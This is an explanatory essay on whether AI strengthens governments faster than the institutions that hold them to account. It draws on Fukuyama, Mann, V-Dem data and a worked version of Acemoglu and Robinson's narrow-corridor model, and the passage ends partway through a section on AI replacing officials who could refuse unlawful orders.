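# Does AI strengthen governments faster than the institutions that hold them to account?

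## State capacity, rule of law and accountability

Governments use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to choose which tax returns to audit, where to send police and whose benefit payments to stop. How much good or harm this does depends partly on how well the software works, and partly on who notices its errors and how quickly they can stop them. Three terms from comparative politics, the study of how different countries are governed, help describe these factors. *State capacity* is a government's ability to do things such as collect taxes, enforce law and deliver benefits. The *rule of law* means that officials, including the most powerful, must obey laws that courts can enforce. *Accountability* is the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a body or public that can judge it and impose consequences.

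The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama set the three side by side. Fukuyama (2014), in *What Is Political Development?*, treats a political order as some mixture of a state, a rule of law and mechanisms of accountability. The state gathers power and uses it, and the other two hold that power back. The mixtures vary a good deal. In Fukuyama's examples China had a strong state, a weak rule of law and no democracy, while Singapore had a state and a rule of law but very limited democracy. Russia held elections, yet its state was better at suppressing dissent than at delivering services. A liberal democracy has all three in rough balance. A powerful state without serious checks is a dictatorship, and a weak one hemmed in by many rival forces is ineffective and often unstable. (The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson picture this middle ground as a narrow corridor between despotic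 and weak states.)

Fukuyama also distinguishes rule *of* law from rule *by* law, in which law consists of the ruler's commands and does not bind the ruler. A government that rewrites a rule whenever it gets in the way has only rule by law, even if computers apply that rule to millions of people with perfect consistency. Still, Fukuyama acknowledges that regular and transparent rule by law serves some of the same functions as rule of law, because it narrows the ruler's discretion.

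Too many checks on officials can make government work worse. *Rethinking Bureaucracy* (2025), a summary by the Stanford research centre CDDRL of a talk by Fukuyama, describes an upside-down U in which officials perform badly with either too little freedom or too much. Fukuyama thinks officials in the American federal bureaucracy have too little.

### Two kinds of state power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with a "Red Queen" who can have anyone beheaded, provided the person is at hand. Roman and Chinese emperors similarly had almost unlimited authority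 over their subjects but had trouble reaching them. Leaders of modern democracies have less despotic power and cannot have anyone beheaded, but their states have more infrastructural power. These states tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and can enforce their will almost anywhere within a day.

Mann combines the two dimensions into four types of state. The feudal state is low on both, and the imperial state has high despotic but low infrastructural power. Capitalist democracies come close to the type Mann calls bureaucratic, with high infrastructural and low despotic power. Authoritarian states are high on both, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest to this type. Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend.

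Software that finds, sorts and contacts people adds to infrastructural power. Mann expected more infrastructural power to bring more binding rules, which would make despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, more likely. Democracies that are weak against dominant groups are still strong against a person whom an official has found ineligible for a benefit. This is Mann's observation, which he does not test. If it is right, benefit claimants, migrants and suspects will be the first to feel a shift in the balance between governments and the institutions that hold them to account, long before any government cancels an election.

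A state must be able to identify people before it can act on them. *Legibility*, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott, is how easily a state can see and classify people, property and activity. *The Trouble with the View from Above*, Scott's 2010 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, opens with a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Those names suit both towns, but an ambulance dispatcher needs a single name, Route 77. Inherited surnames also help states identify people. When Florence tried in 1427 to list its inhabitants with their wealth, land and ages, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, and the exercise largely failed because people stalled.

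Two of Scott's points apply to AI. Delivering a disability benefit and watching political enemies require the same kind of information about people, so a state that gathers it for one purpose can use it for the other. Official measures also leave things out, and people change their behavior in response to them. For example, France taxed houses by their doors and windows until 1917, so peasants built houses with fewer openings, and their health suffered for more than a century.

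### Who can call a government to account

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, repeats the argument that the word "accountability" dates back to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned. Since then the obligation has reversed, and officials now answer to the public. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an official must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough by this definition, because nobody in particular has to read it or act on it.

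A *check* is any institution or procedure that can detect, stop or remedy a wrongful act of government. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, sort accountability into three types by who does the checking:

- Elections and political parties let citizens remove a government (vertical accountability).
- Legislatures, courts, auditors and ombudsmen check the executive from inside the state (horizontal accountability).
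- The press, civil society groups and active citizens check it from outside formal politics (diagonal accountability).

The institutions that hold governments to account have very unequal powers. Journalists can expose misconduct but cannot punish it. Audit offices and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, can find fault and recommend a remedy, but as Bovens notes, they usually cannot enforce one. They need a parliament to put pressure on the minister. A court can give an order, but only once someone brings a case.

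The types of accountability also develop at different speeds. Lührmann and colleagues scored 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016 and found that checks between institutions began a mostly upward trend only in the late 1980s, and rose less than the other two types. Such checks also take longer to develop after a change of regime. V-Dem's *Political Accountability*, a policy brief from the Varieties of Democracy project in Gothenburg, reports that countries reach high levels of electoral accountability before high levels of the other types. This tendency has exceptions. In South Africa, checks between institutions began to improve in 1984, and electoral accountability rose only after the 1994 elections. But on this evidence, courts, auditors and ombudsmen, the bodies that deal with individual official decisions, tend to develop more slowly than electoral accountability.

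### Measuring the two sides

The most common measure of state capacity is tax revenue as a share of national income (GDP), because taxes are hard to collect and fund everything else a state does. Tax revenue in the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024 (OECD, 2025). Mexico collected 18.3% and Denmark 45.2%. The OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026) gives 21.7% for Latin America and the Caribbean, 19.7% for Asia and the Pacific, and 16.1% for Africa in 2023. Bangladesh collected 6.7%.

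Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, accepts tax revenue as a starting point for measuring state capacity but lists three faults. First, tax rates reflect choice as well as ability, since the United States showed in two world wars that it could collect far more than it does in peacetime. Second, a government can waste what it collects. Third, some governments live on oil or foreign aid, which they can receive without being able to tax effectively. Tokelau, a Pacific territory, is an extreme case, with non-tax revenue at 171.9% of GDP. The quality of the bureaucracy, meaning how far officials are professionally trained and appointed on merit, is a useful second measure, but there is less data on it. Hanson and Sigman combine indicators of taxation, coercion and administration into a single estimate. QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* page lists 170 countries, but the series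 ends in 2015, too early to include any effect of language models on governments.

Accountability is even harder to measure. It has no direct indicator comparable to tax receipts, and a court that exists on paper may never rule against a minister. Lührmann and colleagues therefore ask country experts to judge what institutions do in practice, and use a statistical model to combine the judgements. The model also has to account for ratings that are missing for informative reasons, such as the fairness of elections in a country that holds none. Fukuyama's criticism of expert surveys on government quality applies here too, because experts may interpret the same question differently. Counting cases does not solve the problem, since a court's speed does not show the quality of its justice, and an effective check may deter wrongdoing and leave nothing to count. Even a careful national score cannot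 show whether anyone is overseeing a particular fraud-detection system in a particular ministry.

### Four kinds of system

*Data matching* compares two sets of records about the same people and lists the differences, such as between the income a claimant declared and the income an employer reported. It usually runs on fixed rules and needs no AI in the modern sense. It goes wrong when the records describe different people with the same name, or pay over different periods.

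*Risk scoring* uses a model trained on past cases to score each new case by how closely it resembles those that turned out to be wrong. Even a good model produces many false alarms when such cases are rare. In a hypothetical caseload of 100,000 claims, 2,000 contain an error. A model that flags 80% of the faulty claims and 5% of the sound ones will flag 1,600 faulty claims and 4,900 sound ones, so about three in four flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. The past cases also come from past investigations, so the model reproduces the investigators' habits about whom to look at.

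*Face recognition* turns a photograph into a string of numbers and measures how close those numbers are to the numbers for other photographs. Searching a large database for an unknown face is riskier than comparing a traveller with one passport picture, because each comparison is another chance of error. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search through a million faces returns about ten wrong people.

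*Language-model agents* are newer. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and an agent is a language model that uses tools, such as search, databases and email, to work through a task in many steps. A government might use one to collect a claimant's records from several departments, write a chronology, find the relevant rule and draft the letter. An agent's typical mistake is a fluent sentence that the file does not support. Matching, scoring and face recognition produce leads that a caseworker must then build into a case, so the number of caseworkers limits how many cases a department can open. Agents can do some of that work, which lets a department open more cases with the same number of caseworkers.

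An *automated decision* is an official decision that software of any of these kinds makes or largely determines, whether or not an official signs it.

### One benefit claim

The OECD's *Serving Citizens 2026* (2026) counts claiming a benefit as one of the administrative services that make up some of people's most frequent dealings with public institutions. Suppose a cleaner whose hours have fallen applies for help with her rent in a country that uses all four kinds of system.

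The legislature first passes the rules on who qualifies. A person then applies online, and face recognition compares her selfie with her passport photograph. If the match fails, she may never receive a decision to appeal against, and an ombudsman may be the only official who can take up her complaint. Next, data matching compares her declared pay with tax records. The cheapest safeguard in the process is a letter at this stage that shows her any mismatch and asks her to explain it.

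Then a model scores her claim for risk. She does not know the score exists, and no court has a decision to review. An audit office or a data-protection regulator could still check how many high-scoring claims turn out to be sound. This would be a *system-level audit*, a review of a whole decision system instead of one person's case. Her score is high, so an agent assembles her file and drafts a refusal, which an official reads and signs. An official who has forty such drafts to clear in a morning may add little to the decision.

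She can use most of her legal rights only after the refusal arrives. She can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, which can overturn the decision and order back payment. This is *redress*, the correction of a wrongful decision and repair of the harm. How well she can argue depends on *scrutability*, how easily an outsider can understand what the state decided and why. If hundreds of others receive the same letter, a legal charity or a reporter may spot the pattern, and members of the legislature may question the minister. Voters can respond at the next election, but other issues will probably decide it.

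Software is used on this claim mostly before the letter is sent, while the claimant's own remedies mostly come afterwards. Checks on the earlier stages depend on institutions deciding to examine them.

### Relative speed

None of this settles which side gains more from AI. Mann lists literacy, coinage and faster communication among the techniques that extended the reach of states, but points out that none of them belongs to the state alone. Literacy, for example, also spread among citizens. State capacity can also lag. Fukuyama (2015), in *Why Is Democracy Performing So Poorly?*, blames many democratic setbacks on its failure to keep up with the public's demand for good government. Checks on government can also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. V-Dem reported in March 2026 that the rule of law and checks and balances were the second most common target of leaders moving their countries towards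 autocracy, after freedom of expression.

AI may well help both governments and their overseers, so the question is whether it raises what governments can do faster than it raises the ability of courts, legislatures, watchdogs, the press and citizens to detect, stop and remedy wrongful acts. Suppose a department makes a million decisions a year and a tribunal hears 10,000 appeals, or one for every 100 decisions. If the department later makes five million decisions a year and the tribunal hears 20,000 appeals, the tribunal has doubled its work but hears only one appeal for every 250 decisions. Counts like these are only a rough guide, since a single judgment can end a practice that affected everyone. A better measure is often the *oversight lag*, the time from the start of a wrongful practice until a check stops it. If the lag stays at three years while the department makes five times as many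 decisions, a practice that wrongs the same share of people will affect five times as many of them before it is stopped.

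## A formal model of the contest between state and society

The number of decisions a government makes may affect the number its overseers examine, and vice versa. When a government can do more, people outside it have more reason to organise, and when they do, those who run the state have more reason to strengthen it. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models this interaction mathematically.

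Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 book, *The Narrow Corridor*, presents the idea as a chart of countries, with the power of society along the bottom and the power of the state up the side. The state dominates countries in the upper left, while society dominates those in the lower right, where the state can barely function. Between them is the *narrow corridor*, in which state and society each grow to keep up with the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass*. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu says that "true democracy and liberty don't originate from checks and balances" and credits people who mobilise to defend themselves. If he is right, even a well-designed audit office presumably needs a public willing to fight for it.

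### The equations

The model has two players, an elite that controls the state and a society made up of everyone else. The elite has state capacity, s. Society has *societal capacity*, x, which is the ability of people outside the state to organise, learn what the state does, and resist or correct it. People draw on this capacity when they vote, strike, protest or even use violence. Both capacities range from 0 to 1.

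Each side can invest in its capacity, which wears away at a constant rate, δ (delta), as tax rolls go out of date and associations lose members. Capacity therefore grows only when investment exceeds δ.

The two sides then fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ (sigma) is a random number that stands for luck. It is as likely to favour one side as the other, and small values are more likely than large ones. The stronger side usually wins, but not always.

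An extra unit of capacity is worth having only if it might change the result, which is most likely when the contest is close. The function h is the probability density of σ, and h(x − s) measures the chance that a little extra capacity changes the outcome. It is largest when x equals s and falls as the gap between them grows. Both sides face the same value of h because the contest is equally close for both.

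Each side weighs this benefit against the cost of investing. The marginal cost, c′, is the cost of one more unit of investment, and it typically rises with the amount a side is already investing. If society's capacity, x, is below a threshold, γₓ (gamma), its marginal cost is higher by γₓ − x, and the state's marginal cost rises in the same way when its capacity is below γₛ. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this with the history of Britain's excise tax. The government had to train, pay, monitor and station officers all over the country before the tax could work well, and after that it could add capacity more cheaply. They make the same argument about protest. Between 1758 and 1833, British campaigners moved from scattered local quarrels to national associations, and once these existed, organising became easier.

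A side goes on investing until the marginal benefit no longer exceeds the marginal cost. For society, this means

h(x − s) = cₓ′(investment) + max{γₓ − x, 0}

Solving for investment and subtracting depreciation gives the rate at which society's capacity changes, and the same steps give its twin for the state:

dx/dt = max{(cₓ′)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{γₓ − x, 0}), 0} − δ

ds/dt = max{(cₛ′)⁻¹(h(s − x) − max{γₛ − s, 0}), 0} − δ

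The inverse function (cₓ′)⁻¹ converts a marginal benefit into the amount of investment it justifies. The inner max applies the surcharge only below the threshold, and the outer max stops investment from going negative.

### Three stable outcomes

When the two sides are close in strength, h is large, so both invest more than they lose to depreciation and grow. If they stay close, both reach the maximum, (1, 1). Acemoglu and Robinson call this an *inclusive state*.

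When the state is far ahead, h is small. People outside the state see little point in organising, because a bit more effort would hardly change their odds. As they pull back, the elite also loses its reason to invest, because it has nobody to keep up with. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, traces this "discouragement effect" to the theory of races and cites a survey of experiments on it. Once society falls below its threshold, the surcharge makes rebuilding even harder, and x drops to zero. The result is a *despotic state*, which keeps only as much capacity as is worth maintaining without a rival. In a *weak state*, society keeps a moderate capacity and the state has none.

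The "inclusive" outcome is less beneficial in the basic model than its name suggests. Total income is fixed, so the extra capacity at (1, 1) produces nothing. Each side wins half the time, and the winner takes everything. The benefits of a capable state and a well-organised public appear only in an extended version in the appendix, where capacity raises income.

The three outcomes also depend on the players being short-sighted or impatient. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that all three remain possible when the players look ahead but are impatient enough. Sufficiently patient players always end at (1, 1). Acemoglu and Robinson consider impatience realistic, since ruling families die out and states lose wars, but they do not measure it.

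### One technology in three countries

The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real country. Let h(z) = 1 − |z|, and let the marginal cost be 0.3 + i for both sides, where i is investment. Set δ = 0.1 and both thresholds at 0.35, the values used in Acemoglu and Robinson's own simulation. If both sides are above 0.35, each grows at 0.6 minus the gap between them until it reaches the ceiling of 1. If a side is below 0.35, the surcharge is also subtracted from its growth rate.

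Now a new technology adds 0.3 to state capacity overnight. The table gives each country's position as (x, s), with society first.

| Country | Before | Just after | Ends at, without the technology | Ends at, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near balance | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.9) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Weak society | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.9) | (1, 1) | (0, 0.6) |
| Weak state | (0.7, 0.05) | (0.7, 0.35) | (0.6, 0) | (1, 1) |

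In the country near balance, the gap widens to 0.4. Both sides still grow at 0.2, and society catches up after the state reaches its ceiling.

In the country with a weak society, the gap widens to 0.6, which brings the state's growth to zero. Society also faces the surcharge of 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, so it shrinks at that rate. As it shrinks, the gap widens further and the state begins to decline too. Society ends at zero and the state at 0.6, the same as before the technology arrived. But the elite now wins 92% of contests, up from 75.5% before the technology. Without the technology, the two sides would have ended up even.

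If society gains 0.1 straight after the shock, this country returns to the path to (1, 1), because at (0.4, 0.9) the gap is 0.5 and both sides grow at 0.1. Any immediate gain above about 0.03, a tenth of what the state received, would be enough. Once the country has settled at (0, 0.6), however, society needs a gain of about 0.22 to escape. A late correction must therefore be much larger, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that the longer despotism has lasted, the harder it is for a country to leave it.

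In the country with a weak state, the same technology keeps the state from shrinking to nothing. The gap narrows to 0.35, both sides grow at 0.25, and the country becomes inclusive.

The example departs from two of the paper's assumptions. The function h has a kink at zero, whereas the paper requires it to be smooth, and both sides have the same costs, which the paper rules out for its proofs (though not in its simulation). The shock is also a one-time boost. A technology that lowered the cost of state capacity every year would change the cost function and so shift the boundaries between the three regions.

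Even so, the example suggests that a technology that strengthens the state is neither good nor bad in general. Software that suddenly lets a tax authority find undeclared income may be what a barely functioning state needs, but it may be ruinous where the public was only just keeping up with the state. In the model, the despotic state also ends with less capacity than the inclusive one (0.6 against 1), so an elite that uses technology to escape its critics would leave the state weaker in the long run than if the critics had kept up.

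### Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the outcomes with three places that they consider similar in many respects around 1600. In Switzerland, men from three Alpine cantons swore in 1291 to help each other, and in their charter they refused to accept any judge who had paid for his office or came from outside. The cantons governed themselves partly through assemblies, and in 1315 they defeated the Habsburgs, who had tried to use force against them.

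Brandenburg-Prussia also had assemblies, called the Estates, with which the ruler had to negotiate taxes. In 1653 they granted Frederick William, the Elector, 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the money himself. He used that right to start building a bureaucracy, and he soon taxed without the Estates' consent. By 1659 they had retreated to local business. The Estates lost their power because they gave up control of tax collection as well as the money.

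In Montenegro the clans were so well organised that no ruler could build a state over them. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, the clans revolted, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860.

Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro all faced war, which the sociologist Charles Tilly credited with creating states. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the effect of war, like that of the technology in the example, depended on the starting balance between state and society. The Habsburg threat united the Swiss cantons under a common authority. The Thirty Years War pushed Prussia toward despotism, while long wars with the Ottomans were never enough to create a state in Montenegro.

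The evidence that inclusive states end up with more capacity is limited. Acemoglu and Robinson put tax revenue in 1860 at 5% of national income in Prussia and about 10% in Switzerland. The Prussian figure is a historian's estimate. For Switzerland, they have central revenue of about 1.8% of national income, but no historical data on the cantons, which did most of the taxing. They estimate the missing revenue using data from 1965 and 2018, when cantons and municipalities collected several times as much income tax as the federal government. A ratio from a century later is a poor guide to 1860, particularly since the federal government had no income tax then. Swiss taxes may well have been higher than Prussian ones, but the claim that they were twice as high is a guess.

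### State first, democracy later

An older, influential view holds that a powerful leader or group must build a strong state before mass participation can work. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued this in 1968, and Fukuyama developed a later version in *The Origins of Political Order* (2011). On this view, politicians in a new democracy without a competent bureaucracy have nothing to stop them from using public money and jobs to reward supporters, and the economy suffers. Fukuyama calls building the state first the road to Denmark, with "Denmark" standing for any rich, stable democracy.

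Acemoglu and Robinson argue that building the state first can leave a country stuck in despotism, and their 2018 version labels the route to despotism the "Huntingtonian path". When the state becomes too much stronger than society, the public loses its reason to organise, so society may never catch up. This disagreement matters for governments that introduce automated decisions now and promise oversight later. The state-first view supports that order. In the model, it is sensible for a country with a weak state, harmless where state and society are near balance, and a serious mistake where society is already weaker than the state.

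*One Road to Riches?* (Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough test so far of the state-first view, with economic growth as the outcome. It begins with Denmark, which built its state before it democratised, and Greece, which had a different history. It compares each with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries that estimates what would have happened otherwise. It then covers about 180 countries between 1789 and 2019. One set of regressions tests whether democracy does more for growth where the state is stronger. Matching compares similar countries that democratised with weak and with strong institutions. Sequence analysis sorts whole national histories into types such as "state first" and "democracy first" and tests whether the type predicts growth.

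This gives the state-first view little support. Democratising before building strong institutions did not slow countries' growth. In an essay on the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) website, the four researchers suggest that democratisation, if anything, helps growth even in weak states. They also doubt that dictators often build good bureaucracies, or that the few who do will then agree to give up power.

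This is strong evidence against the state-first claim about growth, but as the same essay notes, it doesn't show whether building the state first prevents civil war or keeps a democracy alive. The results don't vindicate Acemoglu and Robinson either. In their model, a country's early balance between state and society decides where it ends up, so a finding that the order of events hardly matters is slightly at odds with it, although the finding is about growth rather than state capacity.

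In *State First?*, Andersen and Doucette (2020) examine eight versions of the state-first argument about the survival of democracy, using data from 1789 to 2015. Democracies lasted longer and deepened more where the bureaucracy was of high quality, both at the first transition to democracy and afterwards. State capacity, meaning control over territory, had no robust effect. A new democracy therefore seems to benefit more from impartial officials than from greater control over its territory. Software that extends a government's reach without making officials more impartial adds only the kind of capacity for which they found no robust benefit.

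Historians may also dispute the European story on which both camps rely, in which states came first and political constraints followed centuries later. Moller, in *Democracy First or State First?*, argues that strong representative institutions already existed when rulers began to build large states in the sixteenth century. If that is correct, the road to Denmark started with checks in place, which is much closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the Swiss.

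### Looking for the corridor in data

The most direct test of the corridor gave it little support. Murphy and O'Reilly (2023), in *The Expansive Corridor*, plotted countries' historical paths and found very little evidence that a balance between state and society predicts improvement in both.

In *Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor*, Hanioğlu and Yücel (2023) repeated the exercise for 48 countries between 1855 and 2015, and found that most improved on both measures whether inside or outside the corridor. They also calculated how often countries moved between parts of the chart in a decade. Countries in the corridor's bottom corner, where state and society are both weak, moved up into its stronger parts about 10% of the time and fell out of the corridor about 25% of the time. Countries above the corridor, where the state dominates, moved into those stronger parts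 about 16% of the time. Based on these rates, despotism seems easier to leave than the equations imply.

These results don't necessarily refute the theory. Both pairs of researchers drew the corridor's edges themselves, since the book gives none. Their measure of state strength combines four V-Dem indicators, including the rule of law, so a state that obeys its courts scores as stronger and the two axes partly measure the same thing. Acemoglu and Robinson's appendix also contains a version of the model in which the inclusive path opens only after state and society both pass a minimum strength, so a poor record in the bottom corner would be expected. But a theory that can accommodate this much is hard to test, and nobody has yet produced enough cross-country evidence to justify relying on it.

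*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) instead uses language models to measure the strength of state and society in twelve countries, from China and the United States to Zambia and Somalia, over ten-year periods. For each period, four models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, first list the events and trends that strengthened or weakened each side. They then score both sides from 0 to 10 on a fixed scale, with access to their scores for earlier periods. The study took about 1,600 queries and cost roughly $15, a tiny fraction of the price of an expert panel.

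The maps look plausible. Britain stays in the corridor throughout, China and Iran leave it at the top, and Chile drops out with the coup of 1973 and returns after 1990. Zambia is the only country outside the region Songhori assigned it in advance, because the models rate it favorably for its peaceful transfers of power since 1991. Agreement between the models on changes from one period to the next averages a little under 0.7, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want 0.8. For India's state power, it is only 0.16.

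Songhori also compares the scores of one of the four models with V-Dem's expert ratings. The two agree fairly well on society, but for changes in state power the correlation is close to zero in most countries. This is partly because the V-Dem measure concerns control of territory and rates even Iran in the 1880s near the top, so the score has little room to rise as a modern state develops.

Songhori acknowledges that agreement with V-Dem would prove little anyway, because the models have almost certainly trained on V-Dem's data. The same problem is more serious for *The Narrow Corridor* itself. The scoring instructions name the book, and in the one full exchange that Songhori prints, on Britain in the 1830s, the model's answer mentions Acemoglu and Robinson's interpretation of that period. When the model puts Britain in the corridor, it may be repeating the book. The maps are a cheap first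 draft for historians to correct, but they cannot test the theory because they do not show whether a balance between state and society makes both grow.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two players, state and society, which is too few for many questions about AI in government. Applications of the corridor to AI, such as Bullock, Hammond and Krier's, have the same limitation. In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of the book, Dixit (2021) praises its sweep but wants it to examine the conflicts within "state" and "society" and to address counterexamples.

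The model treats the elite as a single group with a single aim, so it leaves out divisions within the elite. Yet Frederick William won in Prussia partly by splitting his opponents, exempting the nobles, who had their own chamber in the Estates, from tax. Acemoglu and Robinson also say that their theory covers the post-communist countries, where the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse found that states grew stronger if parties competed for power. But party competition is largely a contest among people who hold office or hope to, which the equations don't include. A minister whose rivals want the fraud-detection contract to fail faces scrutiny that depends little on x, the strength of society.

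The model also leaves out private firms. A company may add to state capacity by selling a risk-scoring system to a welfare department, and also sell a language model to the legal charity that fights the department's decisions. The company's capacity belongs to neither the state nor society. It has its own interests, and it can raise the price for either customer or refuse to serve one of them.

The equations use arbitrary units of time, so they imply that a late correction must be larger but don't show whether three years is late.

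The model's most important omission for this question is that it does not separate courts from the rest of the state. Acemoglu and Robinson treat resolving disputes as one aspect of state capacity, and they count Switzerland's elected magistrates as evidence of a capable state. A tribunal that cancels a benefit department's decision is then the state acting against itself, which a single number cannot represent. Buying AI only for tax inspectors would raise s, and so would buying it only for judges, but the two purchases would affect a taxpayer with a wrongful bill very differently.

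## The view that governments will outrun their checks

Many researchers expect AI to strengthen governments sooner and more than it strengthens courts, legislatures and the public. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) base this argument on Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they think it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. On the despotic side, the state's power to watch and control people would exceed their power to resist.

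### From the single decision to the election

Bullock and colleagues start with individual decisions. They expect departments to make AI the default for most tasks, because if a system decides claims faster, more cheaply and more accurately than officials do, refusing to use it looks wasteful. Accountability then suffers, because nobody can punish software as they would punish an official. If many departments rely on the same model, one flaw can also cause the same wrong decision in all of them at once, while supervisors mostly watch one office at a time.

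Cheap monitoring could also change what a law means in practice. Human drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and the police mostly let them. But when Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them, it led to a recall by the American road-safety regulator in 2022. Legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that officials would overlook minor breaches, and Bullock and colleagues worry that "perfect enforcement" would make those laws oppressive, though they think it could also expose bad laws that survive only because nobody applies them strictly.

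AGI could replace a government agency's hierarchy of officials with one system that copies itself for each task. Control would then pass to the very few people who direct the system, unless someone deliberately builds in input from others. Bullock and colleagues think this concentration of control may be the most important of the dangers they list for agencies.

Bullock and colleagues are more speculative about the democratic process. They describe "digital twins", models of individual citizens' preferences that could vote on policies for them. If a twin matched its owner's choices 99% of the time, many people might let it vote. Another system could draft the proposals, leaving elected representatives to oversee the software instead of speaking for constituents. Whoever chose the training data would then influence both the proposals and the votes. The experiments that Bullock and colleagues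 cite are far more limited.

### Why governments need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because states need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and the administration. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

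The nearest precedent for a state that can do without its citizens is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and its citizens take less part in politics. If AI did most of the work in an economy, a government could live on taxes on AI profits in the same way. Automated police and weapons would reduce its need for loyal soldiers. Elections could continue, but a government that needed little from voters would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistribution would solve the problem, because people who live on state payments depend on a state that does not depend on them.

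Oil also shows the limits of the argument. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so income that doesn't come from citizens is probably most dangerous where checks are already weak, as the contest model also implies. The argument also depends on AI replacing most human work, but by Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If that share collapsed in some country and its courts and elections still constrained the government, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

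Acemoglu shares some of these worries. In a speech to the Atlantic Council (Acemoglu 2024, *Nobel Laureate*), he named two developments likely to push the world towards authoritarianism. One was AI, because governments use it to collect data and watch people on a large scale, as in China, Russia and Iran. The other was the sense that growth benefits only an elite.

Acemoglu's statements in 2026 are more about work. In August he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a dictator can last a long time without popular support but a liberal democracy cannot, and that wages rose after the Second World War because firms could not expand without more workers. That month he also told the journalist Nick Lichtenberg that he doubts liberal democracy could survive if 50% to 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy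 share the same crisis*).

In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu also argues that freedom needs decentralisation and that large language models work against it, because one model takes in all the data. He gives about a 30% chance that the gains will go mainly to chipmakers, application developers and users rather than the companies that build the models, though he admits to "just making it up". This worry is about companies, which might become rivals of the state as easily as its tools. He is also less fatalistic than Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks societies can steer AI towards helping workers, and in his 2024 speech he pointed out that Germany returned to the corridor after Nazism.

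These arguments mostly concern a future in which AI does much of the work people do now. Four narrower mechanisms could weaken checks on government sooner, and each could operate without the others.

### Watching and classifying people gets cheaper

Surveillance used to need a lot of people. Watching 10,000 street cameras around the clock, with one person per camera, would take 30,000 eight-hour shifts a day, so most footage goes unseen unless someone reports a crime. A model that interprets video removes the need for most of those shifts. According to Oren Etzioni's summary in GeekWire, the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the expense of informants was a built-in handicap for centralised regimes. Without that expense, a government can look for many more offences and for the people who organise protests. If it detains the organisers early, others stay at home and the public loses some of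 its ability to resist.

This argument holds only if the cost of monitoring was what held the government back, and often it was something else. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose model correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the flags and responded slowly and inconsistently.

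For governments to outrun their checks, it must also remain harder for people to hide from the state than for the state to watch them. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" in which people use AI to create complicated financial structures and false identities. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could also watch the government, using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements.

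The mechanism would look doubtful if governments bought these tools and then neither punished more people nor faced fewer protests. Chinese police purchases of face recognition offer one of the few ways to test this.

### Fewer officials can refuse, delay or leak

An unlawful order usually passes through many hands. Suppose each official who handles it has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, whatever the others do. With 200 officials, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten officials, it is about 10%.

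The research organisation Forethought applies this reasoning to the army, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces staff, nobody will be left to "refuse or slow-roll" unlawful orders. The companies that supply the AI are badly placed to intervene, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

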